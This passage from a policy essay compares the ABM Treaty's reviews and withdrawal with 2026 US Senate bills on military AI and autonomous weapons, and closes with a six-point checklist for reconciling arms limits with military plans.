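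The dispute also made the Reykjavik offer ambiguous. Reagan proposed that both sides keep to the testing "permitted" by the treaty, but for a year his government had been claiming that the treaty permitted much more than Moscow thought. If Gorbachev had accepted that wording, the two countries would have signed the same text while planning for different tests. The phrase "applicable technologies" in the American and Chinese language on AI could cause the same problem.

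Under the narrow reading, engineers had to design their experiments around the treaty. By the late 1990s the United States also wanted missile defence for a different purpose, to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Clinton asked Russia to amend the treaty to allow a small national defence, and Russia refused. In October 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld postponed tests in which a ship's radar would have tracked a long-range target missile, because they might have broken the treaty.

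Two months later President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, and the United States left in June 2002. Russia then abandoned START II, a warhead-reduction treaty that had never taken effect.

Critics of the withdrawal said engineers could have done years of useful work without breaking the treaty. They may have been right, since the first interceptors did not go into Alaskan silos until 2004. But the withdrawal was at least open, unlike Russia's breach of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

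The ABM Treaty had a good exit rule and required the two governments to review it jointly every five years. The reviews didn't keep the treaty in force, because Russia had no reason to agree to a change that mainly helped the United States. A review date therefore doesn't guarantee that governments will revise a limit. It does force each government to decide whether its own plan still fits the limit, ideally before engineers schedule a test that would break the agreement.

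### The bills in Congress

None of the American bills on military AI clearly requires the government to review limits and military plans together. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy pilot, introduced two bills on 4 June 2026 that would each cover part of such a review.

The first is the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. It would require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to certify any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human supervision before the Pentagon could field it. Outside testers would attack the weapon with jamming and false signals, and the Pentagon would have to retest it after any significant software update. Accidents and near misses would go into a central record modeled on airline reporting, and operators would regularly be tested on identifying and attacking targets by hand.

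The bill would do less to ensure human control than its title suggests. It would require ways to supervise and stop a weapon only "to the maximum extent practicable", and mostly when "appropriate given system design". A contractor could argue that a drone designed to fly without a radio link doesn't need a way to be called off. The bill also would not prohibit supervised weapons that intercept incoming attacks, such as the automatic guns on a ship or base.

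The second bill is the U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026*, which Kelly introduced with Tom Cotton, a Republican. It would require the Pentagon to start studying by August 2027 how well its people do their jobs when AI is unavailable. The Pentagon could run experiments with and without AI, and would have to measure how long people take to recover lost skills. A senior official would coordinate the study. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, and a second two years later.

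The bill's study comes closer to measuring dependence than any of the other proposals. If it found that crews needed five months to relearn manual targeting, officials would know how much notice they needed before a limit took effect. But the bill addresses people's skills under enemy attack or technical failure. It would not require anyone to examine what happens to a war plan if a treaty or a developer removes the capability.

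The Senate Armed Services Committee included some of Kelly's ideas in its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the provision as Kelly's. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) says the text mostly follows a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and also takes substantial parts of Kelly's.

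The committee's draft would write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law, create the record of accidents, and ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also make the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it chose its targets. The draft does not specify how many strikes one approval may cover. Much of the extra work would go to the testing office in the same year that the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

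In its description of the draft, the Arms Control Association doesn't mention a joint review of limits and plans, although the committee wanted the Pentagon both to follow the new rules and to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would also allow a command like the one Hegseth wants, and it could have required that command to show how its plans would work under the new rules.

Other senators proposed stricter limits. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, describes a bill to stop autonomous weapons from killing without human authorisation. Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons as well as from launching them, but the committee did not accept her proposal. Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would give the Pentagon 90 days to set rules for a clear chain of command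 over each system. It would cover software that only recommends targets, so it would apply to far more of the Pentagon's AI than Kelly's certification would.

By early December Congress had not passed the authorisation act. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House approved its version by 216 to 212 in July, and that the Senate's 50 to 46 vote to take up its own fell short of the 60 votes needed. The House version calls for updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Staff from the two committees were negotiating a compromise.

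If no act passes before 3 January 2027, the bills expire. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee then, so the AI rules may well return even if this year's bill fails. A new bill could add the missing review in a few sentences. Whenever the government proposed a limit on military AI, or a weapon that a proposed limit would affect, the defense secretary and the secretary of state would sign one document explaining how the limit and military plans fit together. They should sign it before the government offers the limit or buys the weapon. Congress should be able to withhold money until it receives the document, since a report without consequences would probably fare no better than the impact statements did.

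### A checklist

Someone who has to judge whether a government has reconciled a limit with a plan can ask for six things:

1. **Named dependence.** The file should list the tasks that would fail or suffer under the limit, with a date and some test evidence for each.
2. **A funded substitute.** The legislature should have voted the money, and the substitute should be ready, with trained crews, before the limit takes effect. A budget request does not count. Under the stopgap budget that ran until 11 December 2026, programmes due to begin in fiscal 2027 generally could not start, as Greenberg Traurig explain, so even a popular substitute would have had to wait.
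3. **Defined terms.** A diplomat, a lawyer and a military planner should each read the limit and decide separately whether it allows the same ten cases. If they disagree about several of them, the wording isn't ready.
4. **A review date.** For AI it should come within a year or so, and sooner after a major model update. The file should also say what finding would change the decision.
5. **An exit rule.** It should say who can end or suspend the limit, how much notice they must give, and what they must tell the other side. If the department that dislikes the limit can cancel it alone, the limit is only a preference.
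6. **An accountable official.** One named person should answer for both the limit and the plan. In the United States only the president is in charge of both the diplomats and the armed forces, so this official needs authority from the president in writing. The officials in Kelly's and Schiff's bills would answer for skills or for weapons, but not for limits.

The first two matter most because a government can fix vague wording or add a missing review date later, but it cannot quickly produce a weapon that nobody ordered. An official who asked in 2008 to see the funding for replacing cluster munitions could have found the problem nine years before the Pentagon abandoned its deadline.
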